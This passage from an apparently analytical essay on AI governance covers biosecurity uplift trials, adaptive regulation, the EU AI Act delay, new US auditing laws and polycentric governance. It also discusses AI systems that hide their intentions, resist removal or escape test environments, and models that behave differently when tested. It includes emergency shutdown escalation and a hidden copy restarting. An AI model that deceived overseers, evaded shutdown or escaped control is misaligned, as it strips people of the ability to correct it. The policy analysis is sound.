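The benefit was modest partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not always tell. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because video can show more clearly than text how to handle cells. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that practical skill remains an obstacle after information becomes easy to find.

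The result is only partly reassuring. Nine novices, split almost evenly between the groups, completed the core tasks within eight weeks, so the difficulty of laboratory work does not stop everyone, even without AI. But the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a continuous project. A terrorist would have to find a laboratory and place suspicious orders, which screening could detect.

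Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes or connect to specialised biological tools. Participants may also learn to use the models better. The trial suggests that in the summer of 2025 there was still time to strengthen biological defences, but it cannot show how much time is left.

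### Where adaptation is weakest

Adaptation works badly when attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. A criminal can rent an open-weight model and attempt thousands of break-ins, only one of which needs to succeed, while a hospital has to keep every important machine secure without interrupting patient care. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker also does not have to wait for a large organisation to change how it works. Toner raises the possibility that someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer in which to prepare.

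Adapting to several threats at once would be harder still. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if new forms of misuse arrive within a few years alongside economic disruption, international turmoil and the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. A separate buffer for each threat helps little if the same people must respond to all of them. A security team that needs six months to repair hospital software and six months to protect the power grid needs a year for both, even if the two dangers arrive together. Governments can hire more experts in advance, but they can't train thousands in a few weeks.

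Adaptation also depends on competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the United States, despite its wealth, is currently good at the legislation and coordination that resilience requires. Poorer countries have fewer specialists and less money, and they had less access to Mythos Preview when it might have helped them prepare. This can also endanger other countries, because a pathogen released in a country without disease monitoring may cross several borders before anyone identifies it.

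Bernardi and colleagues point out that some damage may become permanent if it continues unchecked for even a short time. Compensation can help fraud victims, and engineers can rebuild a power station, but no remedy can reverse the deaths in a pandemic. The case for delaying a capability's spread is strongest for such dangers, even if the delay is short and burdens lawful users considerably.

### Loss of control and emergency shutdowns

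Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have long experience adapting to technology that gives malicious people more powerful tools, but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a danger that develops gradually, as companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the results. Avoidance could mean limiting automation in important decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy. As a defence, laws could protect staff who report problems and require a person to approve certain decisions. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role, much as competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers.

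These measures are sensible while people can still remove the system. They would do much less against a system that hid its intentions and acted to prevent its removal, because they depend on the control that people would have lost. Even a gradual loss of control weakens them over time. *Position*, a 2026 paper on preserving human technical skills, warns that people lose proficiency in tasks they delegate to AI, and that work on resilience has neglected this risk. If nobody remembers how to run a power grid by hand, switching off the AI that controls it may also shut down the grid.

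Gruetzemacher considers how authorities might stop an AI system that was already out of control. In the mildest cases, an operator could isolate it or close a single data centre. More serious incidents might require shutting down many data centres or parts of the internet. In the most extreme case, governments might have to cut off electricity. That could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it would make sense only if the alternative were worse.

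For accidents that unfold too quickly for people to intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when stock markets fall sharply. For a system that resists deliberately, he prefers escalating measures that leaders authorise one at a time. Authorities would have to keep each measure in place until they had removed the threat, since a hidden copy of the system could restart when power returned.

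Leaders may hesitate to order such a shutdown if they expect it to kill many of their own citizens. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that reserves of food and medicine and a more robust power supply would make them more willing to act in time. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the British proposal for shutting down data centres. A minister would find it much easier to give the order knowing that hospitals could manage without cloud services for a week.

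Leaders who are more willing to act might also order a disastrous shutdown in response to a false alarm. That risk is a reason to require very strong evidence before cutting off electricity, but hospitals still need backup supplies. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophic loss of infrastructure, but according to Gruetzemacher, no state has used their findings to increase its resilience.

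## Rules built to be revised, and outside auditors

Restriction and resilience both require governments to guess what AI will soon be able to do and which harms will come first. Adaptive regulation is meant to make wrong guesses less damaging. Legislators include in a rule the procedure for revising it as evidence arrives, so that a change in the technology does not always require a new law.

The procedure is a loop. Officials observe what happens under the rule, compare the results with a stated aim, revise the rule if it is falling short, and start again. Suppose the aim is that no AI agent leaves a test environment without permission, and the first version of the rule requires developers to log their agents' network connections. Each step then has its own requirements:

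| Step | Information | Authority | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Escapes and near misses | To demand reports and inspect records | Days |
| Compare | How often agents escape, and whether logging revealed it | To declare publicly that the rule is failing | Weeks |
| Revise | What would have stopped the escapes, and at what cost | To change the technical requirement without new legislation | Months |
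| Repeat | Whether escapes became rarer | To inspect again on a fixed date | As often as the technology changes |

The speed of revision matters a great deal when a rule contains a number. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, regulators must keep lowering a compute threshold for it to keep covering that capability. Just before each revision, the threshold will be too high by a factor of about 1.6 if they revise it quarterly, 6 if they revise it yearly, and 216 if they revise it every three years, roughly the time the AI Act took from proposal to approval. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public institutions review their AI rules every three or six months.

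### Too early or too late

Adaptive regulation is meant to answer a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can still change how it develops but know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they understand the effects, people and companies depend on the technology, so it is hard to change.

This differs from the "pacing problem", which *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) describes as technology moving so fast that policymakers can only catch up. A faster legislature would reduce that problem, but it would still have to decide before the evidence was available.

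Rules written early can fail badly to cover what they were meant to regulate. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites a 1992 US law on home taping of music, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Its more recent example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and within months DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 reasoning system. That figure excludes the project's other costs, but the bill's threshold was also based on training costs.

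The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, point out that lawmakers could add rules on general-purpose models only because they were still negotiating the Act. If these models had become popular a few years later, the finished law might have been largely ineffective against them.

Frequent revision has drawbacks, however. Schiff notes that companies repeatedly ask for stable definitions because they need to know which rules will apply to their products. Revision also addresses only the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. A government can start with a rough rule and improve it, but the improvement is worth little if the technology has become too entrenched to change by then.

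### What complexity theory adds

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI makes both halves of the dilemma worse. They treat AI and the companies and infrastructure around it as a complex system, one whose many parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. Insect colonies and financial markets are standard examples.

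Such systems grow nonlinearly. The computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A model's average prediction error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, so past tests are a poor guide to the dangers of future models.

Complex systems also contain feedback loops. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence the prices it uses for its next predictions. Similarly, if developers train models on text from earlier models, errors may accumulate from one generation to the next.

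Finally, failures can cascade. A power cut can bring down the internet connections that the grid relies on, causing more power cuts. Products that use the same AI model may fail together. Kolt and colleagues criticise the AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because cascades are often hard to foresee.

They derive three principles for designing rules. Governments should be able to intervene early and on a large scale, with automated monitoring where there is too much for people to check. Institutions should adjust their rules continually in response to feedback. Officials should act on less evidence than usual where a harm could spread quickly. For instance, they might tighten a safety standard on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report.

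The third principle rests on the claim that the harm from delay often grows exponentially, while the burden of early action grows only linearly. Suppose 100 firms use a faulty automated trading tool and the number doubles every week. A regulator who acts after two weeks must deal with 400 affected firms, and one who acts after eight weeks must deal with 25,600. A precaution that requires a little extra work from each firm may do much less harm than waiting.

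More generally, if early action costs c, a cascade would cost L, and the chance that the warning is correct is p, acting is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

If a cascade would do a thousand times as much harm as the precaution, officials should act on any warning with more than a one in a thousand chance of being right. Most of those warnings will be false alarms, so a government that follows the formula may lose the public support it needs to act on the next warning. This loss belongs in c but is hard to estimate.

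The argument fits some AI risks better than others. A flaw in a widely used model, or an agent that copies itself, could spread in the way the theory describes, but a biased hiring tool at one employer would not. Kolt and colleagues accept that much depends on how closely an AI system connects to others, and they leave setting actual thresholds to later work. Complexity also makes the effects of early intervention harder to predict, which gives officials a reason to choose measures they can withdraw.

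### Restrict now or prepare to restrict

Reuel and Undheim borrow the idea of adaptive governance from environmental management. They contrast it with traditional regulation, which they describe as slow, static and controlled by a few actors. They want binding minimum standards set immediately, based on current knowledge, with revisions scheduled in advance.

Committees inside government would lead the revisions. Each would have permanent officials and would invite experts from industry, universities and civil society to review technical progress. New requirements the committees recommended would go through a shortened approval process. To pay for the research, Reuel and Undheim suggest requiring that about 3% of AI investment go to governance and safety. They recommend starting with pilot programmes because governments do not yet know which measures work.

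Winter and Bullock would put off most restrictions and spend heavily on the state's ability to impose them later, an approach they call "radical optionality". They assume that within ten years AI might transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody knows what form this would take, that such a technology would eventually need some government oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years.

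Most of their measures help officials learn. Developers would report test results and security precautions to government, outside auditors would check those reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers even if their company had broken no rule. Governments would also hire more technical experts and help companies guard their models. Winter and Bullock think the burden on industry would be slight. They say a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

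They would accept almost any cost to the taxpayer, because they think even a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would be worth the money. This reasoning is too permissive. It would justify nearly every programme that someone could connect to transformative AI, and experts who staff one programme cannot staff another.

The more serious difficulty is that a warning is of limited use to an agency that cannot order anyone to reduce the danger. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. If American officials had received a prompt report of the July attack on Hugging Face, they might still have needed new legislation to make developers isolate their tests. By Winter and Bullock's count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

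Winter and Bullock do favour rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs, which would partly solve this problem. A legislature could debate the power calmly, define the trigger and limit what officials may do. They also argue for guarding weights because theft removes a government's option of controlling a model. They do not extend the argument to publication, but publishing the weights removes that option just as completely, which is a reason to delay the open release of at least the most dangerous models.

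The three positions differ over which mistake is easier to correct. Winter and Bullock expect regulations to be harder to undo than people think, so they would rather begin with few. Kolt and colleagues worry more about harms that develop faster than anyone can respond. Reuel and Undheim hope that scheduled revision will keep early mistakes small, but that depends on governments using their powers to revise.

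### How the EU can change the AI Act

The AI Act contains several such powers. The Commission can amend certain parts of the law through a delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. It can change the compute threshold for systemic risk and the list of high-risk uses this way. Reuel and Undheim complained in 2024 that the threshold came without any provision for updating it, but the final Act includes one.

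Other details are set outside the statute. European standards bodies write technical standards, and companies that follow the official ones are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Under a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers prepare a safety framework and report on how each model complies with it. Experts can revise a standard or a code without amending the law. The Commission also updates its guidelines, on its own initiative or when member states or its AI Office ask.

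The Commission cannot use these powers to change the Act's basic design. Winter and Bullock cite the judgement that the Act's "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". For example, the Commission can change the number used to identify a powerful model, but it cannot decide to regulate companies instead of models.

The Act is also vague about what should prompt a change. Schiff notes that it contains criteria for updating the list of high-risk uses, but Kolt and colleagues find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove a use. They partly defend the vagueness, since legislators cannot anticipate every relevant kind of evidence. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials changed a rule because of evidence or pressure.

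### The 2026 Omnibus: learning or lobbying?

The largest revision to the AI Act so far postponed the duties on high-risk uses, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. National Law Review reported that it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the duties by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and by two years for AI in regulated products.

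Delay made practical sense because the technical standards were not ready, and without them companies would have had to guess what the law's general requirements meant in practice. Officials had learned that part of their plan was not working. The same amendment added the ban on non-consensual sexual images to address a harm people were already suffering.

But large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, well before the Commission made its proposal. Political opinion was also shifting in their favor. Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which Winter and Bullock quote, had urged the EU to concentrate on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China".

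Lobbyists were right that the standards were missing. But the EU had no evidence about whether the law would achieve its main aim of protecting people's health, safety and rights, because no high-risk duty had yet applied. Officials could have started on time with duties that depend less on standards, such as keeping records, and learned from those. The postponement is best understood as a response to what officials had learned about companies' ability to comply, though industry pressure helped make the remedy a long delay for all the high-risk duties.

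The Commission's original proposal was closer to adaptive regulation. The duties would have started a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates lawmakers eventually chose. Outsiders could have checked whether the standards and support were available. Unlike fixed dates, however, the proposal would have given companies a reason to work slowly on the standards they help write.

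### What the new auditing laws require

A regulator that relies on developers' own reports will learn mostly what developers notice and choose to disclose. Independent auditors are supposed to provide a second source. In 2026, two American states passed laws on AI auditing, and the White House obtained a voluntary agreement that includes auditing.

Illinois was the first state to require audits. Under SB 315, signed on 6 July, a large frontier developer must retain an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary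 within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act also sets rules on record-keeping and auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", meaning one with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay such an organisation at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must also review its criteria regularly, which makes the auditing scheme a form of adaptive regulation.

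The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls for an AI system meet state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules on conflicts of interest, a way to report misconduct, and whistleblower protection for auditors' employees.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

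| Measure | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the Act, and the controls behind it | The developer must still publish a summary |
| California's SB 813 | A developer that volunteers | The risks of an AI system or model | No penalty for the developer; the agency can withdraw an auditor's status |
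| California's AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | A dishonest auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the attorney general |
| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Internal controls | No legal penalty |

None of these arrangements requires developers to pass an audit before releasing a model. SB 315 largely follows the Californian and New York laws on frontier models, so an unfavourable audit in Illinois seems likely to bring bad publicity, and perhaps action over the underlying breach, but not an automatic halt. SB 813 gives developers a milder incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

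An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards for exceeding it, according to an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the commission. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls what remains a "voluntary flexible framework" in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step and that auditing requirements are likely to follow.

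### Checking the plan or checking the danger

Winter and Bullock want auditors to check both whether a company did what it promised and whether those promises were enough. The law firms Skadden and Wilson Sonsini describe the Illinois audit as a check on compliance, while Crowell & Moring write that it will examine the risks of models and the measures taken against those risks.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will review its agents' network activity once a month. An auditor who finds records of twelve reviews for the year will report full compliance. But the July attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so monthly reviews would probably have come too late. Only an auditor who can criticise the framework itself would point that out.

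Judging a framework takes more skill than checking records, and there is less agreement on how to do it. Financial auditors work with accounting rules that their profession has refined over generations, but AI auditors have no comparable way of deciding whether a model is safe enough. The compulsory audits in Illinois may also begin a year before California's registry opens. Early audits may therefore be most useful for finding missing records and broken promises.

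### Who influences the auditors and the revisions?

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain undue influence over the body that is supposed to oversee them. Auditors are vulnerable to it when they depend on those companies for money and access. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

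METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so dependence does not always produce a lenient report. The concern is greater for a commercial auditor that hopes to be hired again, and SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that incentive. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during an audit. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

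A state agency could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a levy on developers. The agency would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, and companies might reasonably worry about sharing secrets with an auditor they had not chosen. Strict confidentiality rules could reduce that worry without making auditors much less independent.

Rules that change often may also be easier for industry to capture. Every review is another chance to lobby, and a large company can afford to attend them all while a small charity cannot. Reuel and Undheim list capture among the risks of adaptive governance and want public funding for independent experts, modeled on the UN's climate panel. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

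Fixed laws offer less protection than this objection implies, because companies can lobby before a law passes. New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's ban on deploying dangerous models before it took effect. A revision procedure can at least require officials to publish the evidence they relied on and the reasons for each change. It works best if the law states in advance what kinds of evidence would justify loosening or tightening a rule.

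### Slow evidence and irreversible harm

An annual audit is far too slow to stop an attack that takes three days, so Illinois combines audits with incident reports. Developers must send these reports within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Officials can use the reports to learn quickly what went wrong, and the audits may help them find out why it keeps happening.

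Officials can save more time by deciding beforehand how they will respond. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers, under which stricter controls apply automatically once a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears. For example, if a model completes a simulated attack on a company network unaided, a rule might require its developer to suspend outside access until independent experts have examined the model. The argument over how strict to be then takes place before the emergency. A trigger still depends on good tests, and a developer that tests too little may never set it off.

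A procedure for learning from mistakes cannot deal with irreversible ones. If a published model helps someone start a pandemic, the regulator will have strong evidence for a better rule but no way to apply it to the copies already in circulation. Kolt and colleagues favor acting before the evidence is complete in such cases. Winter and Bullock reply that a strict precautionary rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, along with benefits that might include preventing a pandemic.

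That argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against a short delay for a particular model, because a government can lift the delay. Where a release might do permanent damage, it therefore makes sense to start with the stricter rule and relax it as evidence of safety accumulates.

Winter and Bullock are right that temporary restrictions can become permanent through inertia. An expiry date would help. For instance, a restriction could lapse after six months unless officials published new evidence for keeping it and the developer had a chance to challenge that evidence.

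## Governance by many centres, and the claim that AI has no outside

Adaptive regulation works only if officials can see what AI is doing and change it. In *Governing Hyperobjects* (2025), the economist Jason Potts argues that they can do neither. His argument against containment is the most radical, because he thinks AI is the wrong kind of thing to regulate at all.

### What a hyperobject is

In a 2013 book, the philosopher Timothy Morton uses "hyperobject" to mean a real, physical thing so spread out in space and time that nobody can perceive all of it. Morton's main example is global warming. A person can feel a hot day or watch a river flood, but can detect the warming itself only through measurements and computer models. Hyperobjects also entangle people in ways they can't escape, and they consist of relations among many things, so no single part is the object.

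Potts puts AI in the same class as global warming, nuclear waste and the internet. A chatbot user sees one conversation, but behind it are data centres, training text written by millions of people, and companies that build products on the model. Potts concedes that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate, and applies the term only to AI as a whole, as it develops worldwide. This is a large concession because most containment measures target particular chips, models or companies.

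### The argument step by step

Potts distinguishes regulation, in which an authority imposes control from outside, from governance, in which participants make and adapt rules among themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To regulate a system, an authority needs a position outside it from which to act, and a model of it that shows what its actions will do.
2. AI is so widely distributed, and so entangled with the rest of society, that no authority stands outside it.
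3. AI is also too complex and changeable for anyone to build a stable model of it.
4. Therefore no authority can regulate AI.
5. People inside a system can still shape it, using partial models and local feedback.
6. Therefore the only way to govern AI is from within.

In *How Power Works*, the former British diplomat Carne Ross reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that AI is a complex system, and that stability in such a system can come only from the behaviour of its members, not from an authority above them. Kolt and colleagues also start from complexity theory but conclude that governments should intervene early and on a large scale, so complexity alone doesn't settle how AI should be governed.

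### Central banks act from inside the economy

Potts illustrates regulation by feedback with a central bank, which compares inflation with a target and adjusts interest rates. A simple version of the rule is:

i = i* + k(π − π*)

Here i is the interest rate the bank sets, i* is the rate it considers normal, π is inflation, π* is the target, and k measures how strongly the bank responds. If the normal rate is 3%, the target is 2% and k is 1.5, the bank sets a rate of 6% when inflation is 4%.

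The bank does all this from inside the economy. It lends to other banks, and its announcements alone can change what companies charge. Its model is partial too, because nobody can observe the normal rate and statisticians estimate inflation from a sample of prices. In 2021 the US Federal Reserve wrongly expected high inflation to pass quickly, and consumer price inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. The bank raised its rate from near zero to above 5%, and by June 2023 inflation was 3%, although economists disagree about how much of the fall the bank caused.

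The requirement of an outside position and a reliable model is therefore too strict. A central bank needs only an instrument that others can't easily avoid and a measurement good enough to show whether to tighten or relax policy. If Potts replied that central banks govern from within, then governing from within could also include licences, audits and chip controls, as long as officials treat their models as provisional, and his conclusion would no longer count against those measures.

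Unlike central banks, AI regulators have no agreed number to watch, such as a monthly index of how dangerous AI has become. This is a serious difficulty, but better testing and incident reporting would reduce it.

### The parts of AI that officials can find

Whether AI is too distributed to regulate depends on which part of it an authority wants to control. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how concentrated production is. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. At several steps in the chip supply chain, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. A government that wants to inspect frontier training therefore has few sites to inspect.

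Morton's own examples also count against the claim that nobody can control a hyperobject. One is all the plutonium on Earth, which nobody can see at once and which will remain radioactive for many thousands of years. Inspectors still weigh it plant by plant, and can act on each part without grasping the whole.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light, is perhaps the best test of the argument. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The damage fits Morton's description well because it was invisible, worldwide and due to last for decades, and it came from many millions of ordinary products.

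Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They made no attempt to track every refrigerator. Instead, they limited how much of the chemicals each country could produce and consume, with consumption defined as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials could obtain these figures from manufacturers and customs records. Few companies made CFCs, and one of them, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country can't comply by switching to a smaller quantity of a more destructive one.

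The original target was to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to end almost all of it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification.

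Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Countries have phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Cheating has occurred. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

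The treaty succeeded partly for reasons that do not apply to AI. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and customers did not care which gas kept their food cold. Other countries can detect a secret CFC factory by sampling the air for leaked gas, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. Producing more CFCs also requires manufacturing, whereas a finished model can be copied at almost no cost. In these respects AI chips resemble CFCs much more than finished models do.

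Without such advantages, governments have had far less success in cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Climate change involves the same atmosphere and has also been the subject of treaties for decades, but carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy. The number of sources and the availability of substitutes seem to matter more than the size of the thing being governed. This suggests that governments have a reasonable chance of controlling large AI training runs but a poor chance of controlling every use of the resulting models.

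### What survives of the argument

Potts's argument is much stronger for AI that is already in wide use. According to the United Nations panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the developer of an open-weight model can do almost nothing to prevent misuse once people have downloaded it. No agency can observe all this use, let alone approve it in advance.

Investigators may also depend on the technology they are examining, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face. Some models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so testing can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. These facts support the claim that oversight will be partial, but they do not make oversight useless. Some limits could also be reduced. Governments see little of companies' own safety data mainly because the law lets developers decide what to share, and legislators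 could change that law.

Potts thinks people can learn how a hyperobject will behave only by letting it operate and watching the results. This may be acceptable for a new tutoring service, but it is a dangerous way to learn about severe risks, such as whether a model can help someone start a pandemic.

### Ostrom's conditions for managing a commons

Potts draws a positive model from the work of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Ostrom studied resources that many people share and that each person's use depletes, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. She found communities that had managed such resources for centuries without private owners or state control, although economists had often assumed that one or the other was needed to keep each user from taking too much.

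In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The rule limited grazing, and neighbours could easily check it. From many such cases Ostrom drew eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. General-purpose AI meets them unevenly:

| Ostrom's condition | How far general-purpose AI meets it |
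|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Met for a company's online service; unmet for downloaded weights |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in line with benefits | Partly met: countries adapt their rules, but outsiders often bear the harm |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Mostly unmet |
| Monitoring by users or people answerable to them | Partly met where research is open; weak for closed models |
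| Penalties that start small and increase | Met on some platforms; unmet for anonymous users of open models |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Mostly unmet across borders |
| Governments accept the community's right to make its own rules | Largely met for open-source groups and standards bodies |
| For large resources, small units nested within larger ones | Partly met: many layers exist, but the links between them are weak |

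The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

A deeper problem is that using a model's weights does not deplete them, whereas grazing depletes a shared pasture. Ostrom's work applies more directly to computing power and the time of volunteers who repair open-source software, since both can run short. Herders also have a strong reason to restrain one another, because overgrazing ruins their own livelihood. Members of a group that releases a dangerous model may have less reason to do so, because the harm may fall mostly on strangers.

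Ostrom is also closely associated with polycentric governance, in which many partly independent centres make rules with no single authority above them. Her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues described American metropolitan areas this way in 1961, and she later applied the idea to climate change. She argued that cities, companies and countries could each begin cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty, and could copy whatever worked elsewhere.

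### Rules enforced in software

Potts adds rules that software carries out, such as smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It acts automatically when certain conditions are met, for example by releasing a payment once a contributor's computer has completed its share of a task. The idea follows the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which means that the design of software can constrain people much as legislation does.

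Such rules are easy to enforce, but programmers make mistakes. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, and took about $50 million worth of cryptocurrency. The code allowed the transfer, so people had to judge whether it should stand. Most of those running the blockchain agreed to alter its records to return the money.

Software rules also bind only those who use the software, so they offer little control over a model that people have downloaded.

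### EleutherAI and Prime Intellect

Some AI developers already govern themselves in ways that resemble Potts's proposal. In *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025), Luis Lozano Paredes describes three of them, including EleutherAI and Prime Intellect.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, after OpenAI declined to publish the weights of GPT-3. It had no formal membership or constitution. Its members did their research in public, so anyone could find errors or raise concerns. Lozano Paredes credits them with replicating state-of-the-art models, which is somewhat generous. Their largest early model, released in 2022, had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and they trained it on chips that a cloud company provided.

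Openness worked well as monitoring, but members had no strong penalty to impose. They could ban someone from the chat server but not take back a model. One of their data sets, the Pile, included a large collection of pirated books. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had the collection removed from its main host, though copies remained in circulation. The group relied on copyright law, which the community had no part in making. EleutherAI became a formal non-profit institute that year, which suggests informal arrangements were no longer enough for the work it wanted to do.

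Prime Intellect, a company that pools computing power from contributors around the world, relies more heavily on formal rules. Lozano Paredes describes a system in which smart contracts contain the rules, software verifies contributors' work, and people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. This solves a problem of trust between strangers, because the software can catch faked work without involving a court.

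However, checking that a computer has done its work correctly does not show whether the resulting model will help someone make a pathogen. Voting by tokens also gives wealthy investors more power. An investor with 51% of the tokens would win every vote decided by simple majority, no matter how many people contributed chips. And if pooled training became competitive with training in a single large cluster, the main reason to think governments can find frontier developers would be weaker. Slow connections between distant computers make it hard for pooled training to compete, though developers are working on ways around them.

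Lozano Paredes presents these communities as experiments and does not claim that they solve the problem. They show that people can organise AI research without a central authority, but they provide little evidence about restraining dangerous capabilities, since each was set up to make AI more widely available.

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

Governments have also built an international system with many centres, though mostly without planning it. Its newest parts are a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue, both created by a 2025 resolution of the UN General Assembly.

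The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise evidence and disagreements but do not recommend policies, and their first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Their preliminary report came out days before governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Dialogue. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Earlier international discussions mostly took place in smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD.

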